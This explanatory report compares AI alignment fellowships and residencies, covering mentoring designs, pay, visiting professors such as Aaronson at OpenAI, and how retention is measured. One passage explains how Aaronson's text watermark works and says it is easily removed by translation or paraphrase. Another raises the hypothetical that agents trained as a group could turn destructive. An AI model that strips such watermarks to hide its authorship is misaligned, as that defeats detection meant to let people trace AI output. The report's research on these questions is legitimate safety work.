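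A group from one field can also continue without the organizer. In 2023, CAIS held a three-day workshop on law and AI safety for 20 legal academics, policy researchers and policymakers. Some of them later founded a consortium of legal academics, even though the workshop was much shorter than a fellowship.

The disadvantage is less contact with technical research. CAIS's news list for the fellowship has 13 papers and drafts, and only one, a survey of deception by AI systems, has CAIS staff among its authors. PIBBSS fellows had to explain their ideas to mentors and colleagues who didn't share their assumptions, but a philosopher there had fewer colleagues who could spot a mistake in a philosophical argument.

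How much this matters depends on the project. Decision theorists can check Thornley's proofs without having trained a model, but the case for language agents depends on whether a language model will notice that it is part of an agent, which these theorists can't settle. An organizer with a cohort of philosophers could pay a machine-learning researcher to check each draft for false technical assumptions before it goes to a journal. At two days per draft, 18 papers would take 36 working days, which is a small addition to seven months of full-time work by a dozen people.

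## Assigning a mentor's project or leaving fellows their own

Programs differ widely in who chooses the problem a fellow works on. Fellows usually settle on one before they arrive or in the first few weeks. A machine-learning researcher who checks a philosopher's draft at the end of the fellowship can correct a false assumption, but by then it is too late to choose a different problem.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the problem | Example |
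|---|---|---|
| Mentor's project | The mentor, often by offering a list | Vanessa Kosoy's projects in mathematical alignment theory |
| Jointly framed project | The fellow and the mentor, in conversation | PIBBSS's winter fellowship in Cape Town |
| Fellow's own project with an adviser | The fellow, while the adviser criticizes | Refine, a 2022 program at the AI company Conjecture |
| No mentor | The fellow | A handful of PIBBSS fellows in 2023 |

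Many programs fall between these two approaches. MATS lets each mentor set the terms. MATS's *Active Site* describes a set project, simulating how much AI models help people with laboratory biology, but its mentors would also accept a fellow who made a good case for a different project with similar goals. MATS's *Byron Cohen* offers more freedom. The mentor outlines some areas, and the fellow can try several projects in the first week before picking one the mentor agrees is useful and feasible.

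### The case for each end

Newcomers often misjudge which problems matter and repeat ideas that others have already found inadequate. When Conjecture announced Refine, a reader new to the field suggested penalizing an AI system for using more computing power than it started with. Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, raised several problems with this. People may be unable to enforce a limit on a system much smarter than they are. A tight limit will make the system less useful, so developers will prefer one without a limit, while a loose limit may guarantee nothing. Even if a safe amount exists for each task, someone has to work out what it is. A newcomer working alone could spend a month on the idea before finding these objections, which a mentor could raise in ten minutes.

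Shimi also made the best argument for letting newcomers choose their own projects, in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*. No existing approach to alignment looks like a full solution, so the field needs people who see the problem differently. But someone who learns the subject from one mentor also absorbs that mentor's assumptions about the problem, and then finds it hard to imagine a very different approach. If Shimi is right, a program that recruits a biologist and assigns them a standard machine-learning project trains them out of the perspective it recruited them for.

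Alignment programs are too small and too new to test these arguments well, but universities have long records of people who changed fields. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 171,347 applications to PhD programs at a large public university. Students who moved an average distance from their previous subject took longer to graduate. At any given time, their graduation rate was 10.7% lower than that of comparable students who had not moved. They published about as much as the others and were no more likely to be among the most cited.

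This counts against the hope that outsiders make up for a slow start with an occasional spectacular success. But a doctoral program has its own requirements, and most of these students probably worked on their new department's problems in its usual way. The study doesn't show what they would have done if they had been free to choose their own problems and methods.

Two studies of scientific careers suggest a compromise. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* found that trainees in the life sciences were more likely to stay in research and train others if their publications resembled each mentor's, but less likely if their mentors' work was similar to each other's. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. PhD students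 with several supervisors did better than those with one, as measured by how many students they later supervised. Students whose supervisors came from very different specialties were more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise none.

These are correlations, and ambitious students may seek out unusual pairs of supervisors. Still, they are some reason for organizers to find each fellow one adviser in alignment and another in the fellow's home field, and to expect some of these projects to fail.

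### Refine

Refine gave participants more freedom than most programs. It ran from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for five people's stipends, travel and housing. Shimi modeled it on startup incubators, which help founders develop their own ideas. The aim was to produce researchers who, like Wentworth or Kosoy, had radically different agendas of their own.

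The first two weeks covered the history and philosophy of science and how alignment researchers try to learn about systems that don't exist yet. For the next ten weeks, participants developed ideas and discussed them with Shimi, who looked for hidden assumptions, promising parts and flaws. Participants pursued an idea if the discussion suggested a way forward, and otherwise wrote it up and started on another. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor, someone who can criticize many approaches without promoting one. Five established researchers, including Kosoy and Wentworth, agreed to look at the results of at least some participants.

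*What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi's retrospective for Conjecture, scores the program 0 out of 5 on its original aim. Two participants were pursuing their own research, but it was not radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still working out a direction, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

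Refine's five participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. The posts listed on the forum's *Refine* page include one by Chin Ze Shen on approaching AI safety as a technical engineering problem and one by Paul Bricman on testing alignment proposals against risk scenarios. All five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it was more useful than what they would otherwise have done. One of them, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, is now an organizer at Iliad.

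Shimi blamed three parts of the design:

- **Recruitment.** Conjecture advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two communities already interested in AI risk, so it was never going to find a linguist or a sociologist.
- **Selection.** Independent researchers need to generate ideas, learn from mistakes, cope with the strain of working alone and want to start on alignment at once. Every participant was weak in at least one of these.
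- **Teaching.** Participants spent too much time discussing ideas and too little on exercises, on finding holes in existing accounts of the problem, and on a quick tour of what others had done.

Conjecture did not plan a second cohort. Shimi thought that aiming properly at the target would take much more work, that MATS was already training conceptual researchers well, and that Shimi's own research at Conjecture was more neglected. Shimi had also come to doubt the target, because training researchers in the hope that they will find a solution leaves them to work out what needs to be done, which is the hardest question.

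Refine is weak evidence against giving freedom to people from other disciplines, because only one of its five participants was relatively new to the field. Two already knew it well, and two had thought about it a lot independently. It is also rare for researchers anywhere to develop a radically new agenda in three months. Shimi's list of remedies is more useful evidence. Shimi had kept the teaching short to avoid fixing participants' views, but concluded that they needed to understand existing work sooner. A generalist mentor doesn't remove the problem of inherited assumptions, since much of the discussion at Refine was about two of Shimi's own ideas.

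### Fellows without mentors

Ammann and Nešić write that in PIBBSS's 2023 season, most mentors had one fellow, some had two, and a handful of fellows had no mentor. There were 11 mentors and 18 fellows, so if two to five mentors had a second fellow, 13 to 16 fellows had a mentor and the other two to five did not.

PIBBSS set a "fairly high bar" for letting fellows work without a mentor. The organizers had to be excited about the proposed research and have enough evidence that the fellow could work independently. They thought afterwards that the arrangement had worked well and could ease the shortage of mentors, but they did not compare the results of fellows with and without mentors. Such a comparison would mean little because they had chosen the most independent people to work alone. Fellows without mentors had the same retreats, reports and shared office as everyone else.

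A fellow without a mentor may also have nobody in alignment who can write a detailed reference. Xiang and colleagues found that PhD applicants who changed fields were less likely to get in. Having a recommender who published in the new field reduced this disadvantage by about three-quarters, though the reduction was not statistically significant on the study's main measure.

Some mentored fellows needed little guidance. One 2023 mentor had a general interest in what neuroscience could offer interpretability. The fellow turned that interest into several project ideas, picked a promising one and carried it out. In their meetings, the fellow mostly reported the week's findings. The mentor mainly contributed encouragement, resources and introductions, which take much less time than close supervision.

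### Kosoy's list of projects

Unlike Refine, Kosoy has fellows work on an existing research agenda. According to MATS's *Agent Foundations*, Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to define general intelligence and alignment mathematically, using theories of how machines learn and how compactly a program can describe data. For the summer 2026 PIBBSS fellowship, Kosoy offered to mentor people who would choose a project from a list and work on it alone or in a group. In a typical project, the fellow writes a forum post explaining an existing idea from the agenda in more detail or more rigorously, and might also prove some basic results that later research will need.

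Kosoy required applicants to have proved original theorems and to be considering a career in alignment, but did not require a degree. Exceptional fellows might receive another paid fellowship afterwards.

Kosoy had tried to start a separate program a year earlier. *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025) describes a planned three-month program for two to four participants, with a mathematics test for applicants, weekly video calls and a two-week workshop. Interest was "modest", and Kosoy cancelled the program for lack of funding and directed readers to PIBBSS. After one potential applicant asked to see the projects before spending time on an application, Kosoy had added examples. A program that assigns projects should publish them from the start, because applicants are deciding whether to work on them.

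A project from Kosoy's list is small enough to finish in a summer, and Kosoy knows the subject well enough to spot a mistake quickly. Even if the fellow then leaves alignment, other researchers have a clearer account of the idea. The design also makes good use of mathematicians, because the agenda needs the skills they already have.

The drawback is that every project depends on the same agenda. Kosoy considers it the last best chance of solving the technical problem, but many alignment researchers favor other approaches. If the agenda fails, most of the fellows' work will lose its value.

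There is no public review of summer 2026 yet. Anthropic's fellows also choose among mentors' ideas, and their high publication rate is some evidence for assigned projects, though selective admission may explain much of it.

### An ant biologist under both designs

Matthew Lutz, one of the 2023 PIBBSS fellows, trained as an architect and then studied army ants for a PhD at Princeton. Without a leader, the ants join their bodies to make bridges that shorten the colony's route and scaffolds that catch ants when they fall. At PIBBSS, Lutz ran experiments on what groups of language models might be able to do that a single, more powerful model could not. Carruthers (2024), in *Ant Inspiration in AI Safety*, reports that Lutz went on to a research post shared by the University of York and Advai, a company that tests AI systems.

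A researcher who knows biology may ask about a risk that a machine-learning researcher might not. Worker ants don't reproduce, so natural selection favors traits that help the colony. Developers may likewise train a group of AI agents to perform well as a whole. Lutz warns that such a group could become destructive even if each agent is fairly simple and has no information about what the group is doing.

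A mentor in machine learning might instead assign a benchmark project like the one in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025), which cites Lutz's research on bridges and scaffolds. The table gives an invented example of how a biologist like Lutz might fare under each design.

| | Mentor's project | Fellow's own project |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How well do current models coordinate on standard tasks? | Do agents behave more dangerously when training rewards the group? |
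| Week 1 | Runs the mentor's code and reproduces a published result | Writes down the comparison with ants and where it might fail |
| Week 2 | Designs a new task with the mentor | Reads earlier work and finds that part of the idea already exists |
| Week 3 | Runs the task on several models | Finds a programmer and builds a group of eight agents |
| Week 4 | Fixes errors in the scoring and outlines a paper | Gets confusing first results and narrows the question |
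| Likely output | A machine-learning paper with several authors | A talk and a forum post with a new hypothesis and a small experiment |
| Typical failure | A programmer could have done the work faster, and nothing in it draws on biology | The fellow finds ant-like behavior because the experiment invites it |

The fellow's own project could fail in this way because language models are trained on a lot of text about ants. If the instructions mention scouts, trails and a colony, the agents may just imitate the behavior described in that text. An adviser would tell the fellow to repeat the experiment without those words. The adviser would also suggest comparing the agents with a single model given the same amount of computing, because eight agents have eight chances to find an answer.

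Biologists working alone may also move away from safety work. *LLM Collectives Self-Organize to Solve Problems Following Hallmarks of Biological Collective Intelligence* proposes using what biologists know about collectives to design more capable AI systems. This is a natural project for an ant biologist, but it could worsen the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve.

One of Lutz's early experiments at Advai could serve as a jointly framed project. It resembles the children's game of telephone. One agent in a group of 8 to 16 knows the right answer, and the others start with random guesses. The agents talk in pairs and change partners each round. If every agent that knew the answer passed it to a new one each round, the number that knew it would double each time, and a group of 16 would need only four rounds. In practice, several false versions quickly emerged. Advai wanted to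 know what designers could change to make such groups more resistant to false information.

A biologist might suggest a rule from ants that move to a new nest only after enough scouts have gathered there. Under this rule, an agent would accept an answer only after hearing it from two others. This would fail in the telephone game because only one agent starts with the truth, so at first nobody can hear it from two others unless another agent happens to guess it. The ants' rule works because many scouts inspect the nest for themselves. The biologist and the mentor could change the experiment so that several agents have their own evidence, and measure how many such agents the group needs. In this arrangement, the mentor keeps the project on a safety problem, and the biologist supplies an idea and knows what it depends on.

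### Making mentors go further

Letting a few fellows work independently can make up for having several fewer mentors. PIBBSS had 20 fellows and 14 mentors in 2022, and 18 fellows and 11 mentors in 2023. If each fellow needed an hour of a mentor's time a week for 12 weeks, mentors would have spent an average of about 17 hours each in 2022 and almost 20 in 2023. If four of the 2023 fellows had worked alone, that year's average would have been about 15 hours.

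The ratio of fellows to mentors is a poor measure of how much help a fellow receives. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, each MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or only 1.2 fellows per mentor. But the Active Site mentors offer half an hour of individual meetings a week, or six hours over a 12-week program.

MATS partly makes up for this with research managers, and promised every fellow a dedicated one in its call for summer 2026. On its staff page, MATS describes one manager who helps fellows find research that suits their skills, and another, with a doctorate in reinforcement learning, who gives technical guidance in several areas. Most mentors have their own research to do, but a program can hire managers to notice when a fellow is stuck, help plan the next experiment and decide which questions to save for the mentor.

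Written reports also save time. If a fellow sends two pages before a meeting, the mentor can use the half-hour to make a decision instead of catching up. An organizer or another fellow can read the same pages first and catch simpler problems.

Fellows can also teach one another. AFFINE, an intensive alignment retreat first held in 2026, relies mainly on peer tutoring, with mentors available for individual conversations. In a mixed cohort, a physicist can explain information theory to a biologist, who can explain natural selection in return. After its first season, PIBBSS considered using more peer support, pairing fellows with junior AI researchers, and defining projects more tightly, but warned that it is hard to run a program well with fewer mentors. Newcomers may all make the same mistake, and a manager may not know that someone tried and abandoned an idea years ago. Organizers should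 save mentors' time for judging whether a problem matters and whether the plan could solve it.

### A rule for choosing

No program seems to have randomly assigned similar fellows to a mentor's project or their own, so the following rule is a judgement. It depends on the fellow's seniority, their skill in machine learning and how close their home field is to the problem. A field is close if the fellow can state the problem in its terms and check an answer with its methods.

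- **Little research experience:** assign a mentor's project, whatever the home field or programming skill. PIBBSS's junior fellows needed more structure, and a project that someone else has defined provides it.
- **Experienced, with a close home field:** let the fellow choose the project, with an adviser who raises objections in the first two weeks. Machine-learning skill hardly matters if the work is a proof or a legal argument. If it needs experiments, a fellow without that skill should work with a programmer.
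- **Experienced, with a distant home field:** frame the project jointly, and add a programmer if the fellow can't run the experiments. An adviser from the home field can help to protect what is new in the idea.
- **No mentor:** allow this only for fellows who have already finished independent research and whose question an alignment researcher outside the program considers worth answering. They should still write reports, and the organizer should find them a mentor if the first month goes badly.

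## Hosting established researchers: residencies, sabbaticals and visits

Professors and senior scientists are the most able to work without a mentor but the hardest to bring in for a few months. A postdoc between contracts can leave in September, but a professor has courses on next year's timetable, doctoral students halfway through their theses, and grants that require work for another funder.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, spent two years on leave at OpenAI, starting in 2022. Aaronson hesitated most about leaving the students who had been counting on a course in quantum information.

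Reputation is also a difficulty. A well-known physicist who changes subject becomes a beginner among much younger colleagues, and any weak early paper will appear under a famous name. Some critics suspected that OpenAI only wanted to say that Aaronson was working on the problem. In *OpenAI!*, Aaronson replied that nobody could rule this out and that people would have to judge the work itself.

The Astra Fellowship at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, pays $8,400 a month for five months, according to Cleverhack, or $42,000 in all. That is good money for a postdoc, but a pay cut for many senior professors in the United States. American universities often pay professors for nine months of the year, so a fellowship adds to their income if they visit in summer but has to replace their salary if they visit in spring.

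### The Anthropic Residency

Anthropic's residency for professors, founders and senior engineers opened in the autumn of 2026. It lasts six weeks, three months or six months, pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and requires no background in machine learning.

Anthropic's researchers outline the problems, and the company matches each resident to one that suits their interests and background. Each resident has a mentor, regular one-on-one meetings, access to Anthropic's most advanced models and a computing budget. Potential mentors include Ethan Perez, who leads the Alignment Science team, and Evan Hubinger, whose team stress-tests alignment methods. Residents also get time to study modern machine learning and safety research on their own. Remote work is possible, especially for shorter stays.

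Anthropic's aim is full-time AI research, at the company or elsewhere. A professor who returns home and splits the week between AI and their earlier field would not meet that aim, but might still do a great deal for alignment.

A London version of the residency pays £265,000 to £375,000 a year. According to Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), an automatic summary of the job advertisement, the position is full-time and the work is empirical. Applicants take a technical assessment and should be able to try out ideas quickly. Machine-learning publications are an advantage but not required. Projects may concern security or machine-learning systems instead of alignment, so applicants who want to work on alignment should say so early.

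Applications closed on 22 November 2026, so there are no results to judge yet. Anthropic bases the program on the claim that as AI models improve, research progress depends more on setting a good agenda and judging which questions deserve the effort. The company argues that many senior scientists and engineers already have that judgment and need only learn enough about AI to apply it. Aaronson's leave is a useful test of that idea because it is much better documented than most visits.

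### Scott Aaronson's leave at OpenAI

Aaronson had spent most of his career studying the capabilities and limits of quantum computers, and had avoided getting involved in AI risk for about 15 years. In 2022, readers of his blog asked what would change that. Aaronson replied that it would take a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to solve and had an unusual angle on. Jan Leike of OpenAI read the exchange and wrote to ask whether Aaronson was serious.

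The terms were looser than those of most residencies. Aaronson worked mainly from home in Texas, for family reasons, and occasionally traveled to San Francisco. Aaronson did no teaching but kept 30% of the working week for students, postdocs and a quantum research center at the university. OpenAI required a non-disclosure agreement, but Aaronson could still blog about AI safety in general. The leave was meant to last one year, and Filan (2023) still described it that way in an interview that April, but it lasted two.

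Aaronson arrived at OpenAI without a project. The team there was most excited about debate, and wanted to know whether famous theorems about proofs could show how a weak but honest judge might force a powerful AI system to tell the truth. Aaronson also considered a theory of learning in environments where a single mistake is fatal, and what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output, but his best-known work was on a different subject from any of these.

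### The watermark

In the fall of 2022, Aaronson worked out a way to watermark text so that someone with a secret key could later show that a particular AI model had written it.

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every candidate, and the software normally draws one at random. Aaronson's scheme keeps the probabilities but replaces the random draw. The secret key and the last few words determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate. Without the key, these numbers look random. The software calculates *r*^(1/*p*) for each candidate, where *p* is the candidate's probability, and picks the one with the highest result.

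Each candidate is still chosen with probability *p*, because −ln(*r*)/*p* behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate *p*, and the candidate with the highest *r*^(1/*p*) is the one whose event comes first. Each event's chance of coming first is proportional to its rate. The watermark therefore doesn't make the writing worse, which many people found hard to believe when Aaronson explained it.

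Suppose "big" and "large" are equally likely, and their numbers are 0.9 and 0.4. Squaring them gives 0.81 and 0.16, so the software writes "big". When two words are equally likely, the software always picks the one with the higher number, and the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is ⅔ on average. If a person wrote the text, the numbers for the chosen words should average ½. Over 100 such choices, chance usually moves the average by only about 0.03, so a gap of 0.17 is easy to detect. The detector needs the text and the key but not the user's prompt. When only one continuation makes sense, as after "2 + 2 =", the word carries no signal.

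The watermark is fairly easy to remove, for example by translating the text into French and back or having another model paraphrase it.

Hendrik Kirchner, a colleague at OpenAI, built and tested the scheme. OpenAI's leaders decided not to use it, mainly because they feared customers would dislike it and move to a competitor. Google DeepMind later put a very similar method into its Gemini models but tightly restricted who could check for the watermark. *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* (Aaronson) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude based on Google's method and credited Aaronson. Anthropic plans to let anyone test a text, but *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reports that most people still couldn't in November.

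Two of OpenAI's competitors, Google and later Anthropic, therefore brought the idea to the public. Anthropic did so almost four years after Aaronson thought of it. Aaronson had been free to give many talks about the scheme, including one at Anthropic, and these probably did more for it than anything OpenAI did. Aaronson never published a paper on it. By the time there was a chance to write one, other researchers had adopted the method and improved on it.

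Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment objected that they wanted to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone, not to catch students who cheat on essays. Aaronson answers that watermarking raises the general question of whether an AI system can be built so that its output is recognizable wherever it appears. That is a fair point, but the work belongs mainly to the wider field of AI safety. A host who funds alignment research should expect some visitors to find their best problem in a neighboring area.

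### Aaronson's verdict and later work

Aaronson was on OpenAI's Superalignment team and had a few months of leave left when the company broke up the team in May 2024. The team's departing leaders, Leike and Sutskever, had recruited and managed Aaronson. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson still judged the company mostly favorably. Aaronson found the people there smart, earnest and serious about safety, but noted that most of those Aaronson had met worked on safety, and that good intentions might not survive bad incentives. A commenter replied that a company with something to hide would hardly show it to a temporary visitor. Aaronson agreed that this was possible but thought it unlikely.

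Aaronson also called the 15 years spent avoiding the subject a "huge mistake" and was open to more sabbaticals at AI organizations, but wanted to remain an academic first. Open Philanthropy then recommended $1,650,000 over three years for Aaronson's research at Texas, according to Good Ventures, the foundation it advised. By 2025 two doctoral students and several undergraduates were working on theoretical computer science for alignment. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson offered the group as a "consulting shop" where alignment researchers could bring problems.

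One of its papers concerns a conjecture by Paul Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's. The conjecture can be illustrated with a random network that reads 20 binary digits and outputs 10 numbers, each as likely to be negative as positive. If 10 negatives at once count as a disaster, one input in 1,024 should cause one. There are about a million inputs, so there should be about 1,000 disasters. If the outputs for different inputs are unrelated, the chance of having no disasters is below one in a thousand. Christiano conjectured that whenever a network has none, some short piece of evidence lets an inspector tell it from a random network with high confidence. If he is right, inspectors might be able to confirm that a system never does something terrible without trying every input.

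Aaronson doubts the conjecture and suspects that some networks avoid disaster for reasons nobody can extract. He and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, worked out when the conjecture makes sense for random neural networks. In networks much wider than they are deep, outputs for different inputs are unrelated only if the function inside each unit averages zero on random input. One of the most common functions replaces negative numbers with zero. It doesn't meet this condition, but it does if a suitable constant is subtracted from its output. The result leaves the conjecture open but gives other theorists a precise version to work on.

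The leave probably had a large counterfactual effect, since Aaronson had long declined to work on AI risk. But GPT-3 and similar systems had also changed Aaronson's mind, and might have led to some alignment work even without OpenAI. A similar leave may not have the same effect on every professor, because Aaronson had already started asking what would make the move worthwhile, and a former student had helped create the part of the field where complexity theory was useful.

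### Does good judgment carry over?

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) provide some support for Anthropic's claim about judgment. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of their own company, they found that hiring managers increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise. By August, employees were directing AI agents that worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees' attention had become the scarce resource, because even non-technical staff would have needed half the week to read everything their agents wrote.

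Mathematics has changed in a similar way. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked toward such a proof for many years. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes her suggestion that mathematics could become "heavenly" for people with vision and ideas that AI can help to check and carry out. A mathematician's skill at proving theorems is less useful to an alignment group than it was in 2022, so the case for recruiting one now depends more on judgment.

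But the study of Anthropic covers the whole company, including people who sell products and process contracts. It shows what managers look for, which may differ from what leads to good research. Anthropic also sells the agents that supposedly make technical skill less important.

It is also doubtful that judgment about which problems to work on carries over from one field to another. Aaronson had chosen problems in theoretical computer science for about 25 years, yet his October 2025 talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, describes finding good problems as the "central difficulty". After more than three years, he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could do for alignment and offered a collection of examples instead. AI models can't yet make up for a newcomer's lack of judgment, because they are also poor at evaluating safety proposals.

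Some kinds of judgment probably do carry over. An experienced physicist can recognize an uninformative measurement and knows when to abandon a failing project. Learning which alignment problems matter takes longer. Anthropic seems to allow for this, since its own researchers choose the problems. This is sensible, but it means residents will spend a short placement on someone else's agenda and get little chance to use the skill Anthropic recruited them for. The company could easily check its premise by asking residents to rank a dozen possible projects when they arrive and again when they leave, then comparing both rankings with what the projects achieved.

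### A residency with the visitor's own agenda

The MATS Residency lets researchers follow their own agendas for 6 to 24 months, with advisers from organizations including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. MATS takes up to 30 residents a year and has three tracks: one for people who want help finding their next post, one for longer independent research, and one that can end with the resident starting an organization.

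Residents work full-time but need to be in a MATS office in London, Berkeley or Washington for only a third of the residency. In a six-month residency that is two months, which could be easier than moving for someone with children at school. MATS also pays up to $25,000 toward relocation. The freedom suits scientists who already have an alignment problem to work on, since someone who arrives without one, as Aaronson did, may spend much of a short stay looking for one.

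The Alignment Research Center, the Berkeley nonprofit that Christiano founded, offers 10-week visits throughout the year and hopes to hire visitors who fit in well. It is especially interested in graduate students and postdocs in mathematics, theoretical computer science and physics. A professor who can't visit could send a student and learn about the subject by supervising the student's later work.

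### What each length allows

The pay in this table is Anthropic's annual rate divided by the length of the stay. The other columns are estimates based on the programs described so far.

| Length | Pay | What a newcomer can do | What the university has to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | About $40,000–$58,000 | Learn the main ideas, reproduce a result and write a proposal | Nothing, if the visit is in summer |
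| Three months | $87,500–$125,000 | Finish one small project, if the problem is ready on the first day | Little, though the visit takes the whole summer |
| Six months | $175,000–$250,000 | Drop a first idea, finish a second and draft a paper | A term without teaching |

Aaronson's leave began in late June 2022. A six-week visit would have ended in early August, before the watermark existed. A three-month visit would have ended around the time he worked out the theory, and a six-month one might have left time to start testing it. All three would have ended before OpenAI decided against using the watermark.

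A resident who spends two of the six weeks on self-study has four left for research. Iliad and PIBBSS asked residents in their six-week program to produce only a proposal, and Iliad then replaced the residency with longer programs. A six-week stay is still a good way for a professor and a host to find out whether they want to work together. They could then plan a six-month stay for the following year, which gives the university time to find someone to cover the professor's teaching.

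### Extending a sabbatical

Funders can also pay for researchers' leave without hosting them. Many universities give professors a paid research leave, or sabbatical, about every seven years, but often pay the full salary for only one term. The Simons Foundation, which supports research in mathematics and science, pays to extend these leaves to a full academic year. The foundation's *2026 Simons Fellows in Mathematics Announced* names 50 mathematicians, including Victor Kac at MIT and researchers at Kansas State and Texas A&M.

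An alignment funder could copy this. Suppose a professor earns $160,000 for an academic year of two terms. The university pays for the sabbatical term, and the funder pays $80,000 for the second. That is less than half the pay of the lowest-paid six-month Anthropic resident, and it gives the professor a full year, enough for one term learning the field with an alignment group and one term of research. Ten such awards would cost $800,000 in salaries, about half of Aaronson's three-year grant.

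The scheme would reach only people who are due for a leave. Simons Fellows can carry on with the mathematics they were already doing, but the funder of an alignment sabbatical would have to require professors to name a host and a problem before the year begins. Otherwise, it may just pay for a longer ordinary leave.

### What to settle before the visit

Most of what can go wrong is easier to prevent by letter than to repair later. A host and a visitor should agree on at least these points:

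- **Publication:** who reviews a paper or talk, how long they may take, and whether they can refuse permission. The plan should include time to write the paper. Aaronson's talks spread the watermark, but a visitor with less of a name would need a publication to get the credit.
- **Teaching relief:** who takes over the courses and who pays them. Departments often set their timetables many months ahead, so a professor who applied to Anthropic in November may have to wait until summer 2027 to start. Anthropic tries to be flexible about dates.
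- **Students and existing grants:** how many hours the visitor keeps for them. Aaronson's 30% was a day and a half a week. A full-time contract may rule this out unless the host agrees to an exception.
- **Access to models:** which models the visitor can use, how much computing, and for how long. A referee may ask for another experiment six months after the visit, when the visitor no longer has an account.
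- **Employment:** who pays the salary, insurance and pension. Fellows on Anthropic's program for philosophers, economists and lawyers, for example, work for an outside employer and not for Anthropic itself. Aaronson was a temporary contractor and had no shares in OpenAI, which gives a visitor less reason to stay quiet about a company's faults.
- **A second contact:** who takes over if the mentor leaves. Aaronson lost both managers at once.
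- **Part-time continuation:** whether the visitor can go on working with the group after returning to the university. At the bottom of Anthropic's scale, one day a week for a year would cost $70,000, and the professor could keep the post, the students and the old subject.

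## Keeping people in the field after the program

A program's retention rate depends on how its organizer defines staying in the field. Some definitions include a professor who returns from a residency and spends one day a week on alignment, while others don't. The choice of definition can change the rate more than any improvement to the program.

### What counts as staying

Suppose that a year after a fellowship ends, an organizer asks its 20 former fellows what they are working on. In this invented example, the last column gives the retention rate if everyone in that row and the rows above it counts as having stayed.

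| What the fellow does a year later | Fellows | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time job at an alignment organization or on a company's safety team | 5 | 25% |
| Full-time alignment research on a personal grant | 2 | 35% |
| Another full-time alignment fellowship | 1 | 40% |
| University post in the home field, with two days a week on alignment papers | 4 | 60% |
| Some other job, with one day a week on alignment research | 2 | 70% |
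| Teaches a course on AI safety but does no research on it | 1 | 75% |
| Back in the home field | 3 | – |
| Did not answer | 2 | – |

If the organizer also leaves out the two who didn't answer, the rate becomes 15 of 18, or 83%. The same cohort can therefore have a retention rate of 25% or 83%.

Counting only jobs at alignment organizations as retention makes sense for a program that trains people for those jobs. It works badly for a program aimed at academics, because a law professor who writes about liability for AI disasters would be counted as having left the field. Teaching is harder to classify. A lecturer who introduces 50 students a year to alignment isn't doing alignment research, but may do more for the field than a researcher with one paper.

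An organizer can also count time instead of people. The eight full-time researchers count as 8, the four academics with two days a week as 1.6, and the two people with one day a week as 0.4. Together, the 20 fellows spend as much time on alignment research as 10 people working full-time.

For a cross-disciplinary program, the most useful rate is probably the share of participants who spend at least a day a week on alignment research, whoever employs them, which is 14 of 20 here. The organizer should also publish the other rows and the date of the survey, since the person in another fellowship may be out of the field three months later.

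MATS lets some fellows continue for several months after its main program, and *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes 36 who did so. Within five months of MATS, 61% of them were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Retention was therefore 61% or 83%, depending on whether part-time work counts.

### What 647 profiles show

The broadest evidence comes from *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, for which Christopher Clay went through the profiles of 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships by hand. Clay thought these fellowships, which included MATS, PIBBSS and several AI governance programs, could lead straight to a job. Clay could include only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn.

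| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Did one before | Did one after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 25.8% | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |

The PIBBSS percentages represent eight, five and three people, which is too few to tell whether PIBBSS fellows differ from the rest. One more fellow going on to another program would have raised 9.7% to 12.9%. The contrast between MATS and ERA is more reliable. Clay suspects that ERA works as a feeder for other fellowships, although it is about as competitive as most of them.

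Clay thought it inefficient for more than a tenth of alumni to do another fellowship, since none of the nine fellowships is meant to be much more advanced than the others. A commenter saw nothing wrong with this, because if a fellowship pays for a change of career, some people will need three months and others six. The profiles don't show whether people took a second fellowship to learn more or because they had no job offer, and either reason is plausible for a physicist or a philosopher.

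The true share who go on to another fellowship may be higher, because Clay's data include people who were still in their fellowship and had not had time to start another. Fellows are also more likely to leave less competitive programs off LinkedIn.

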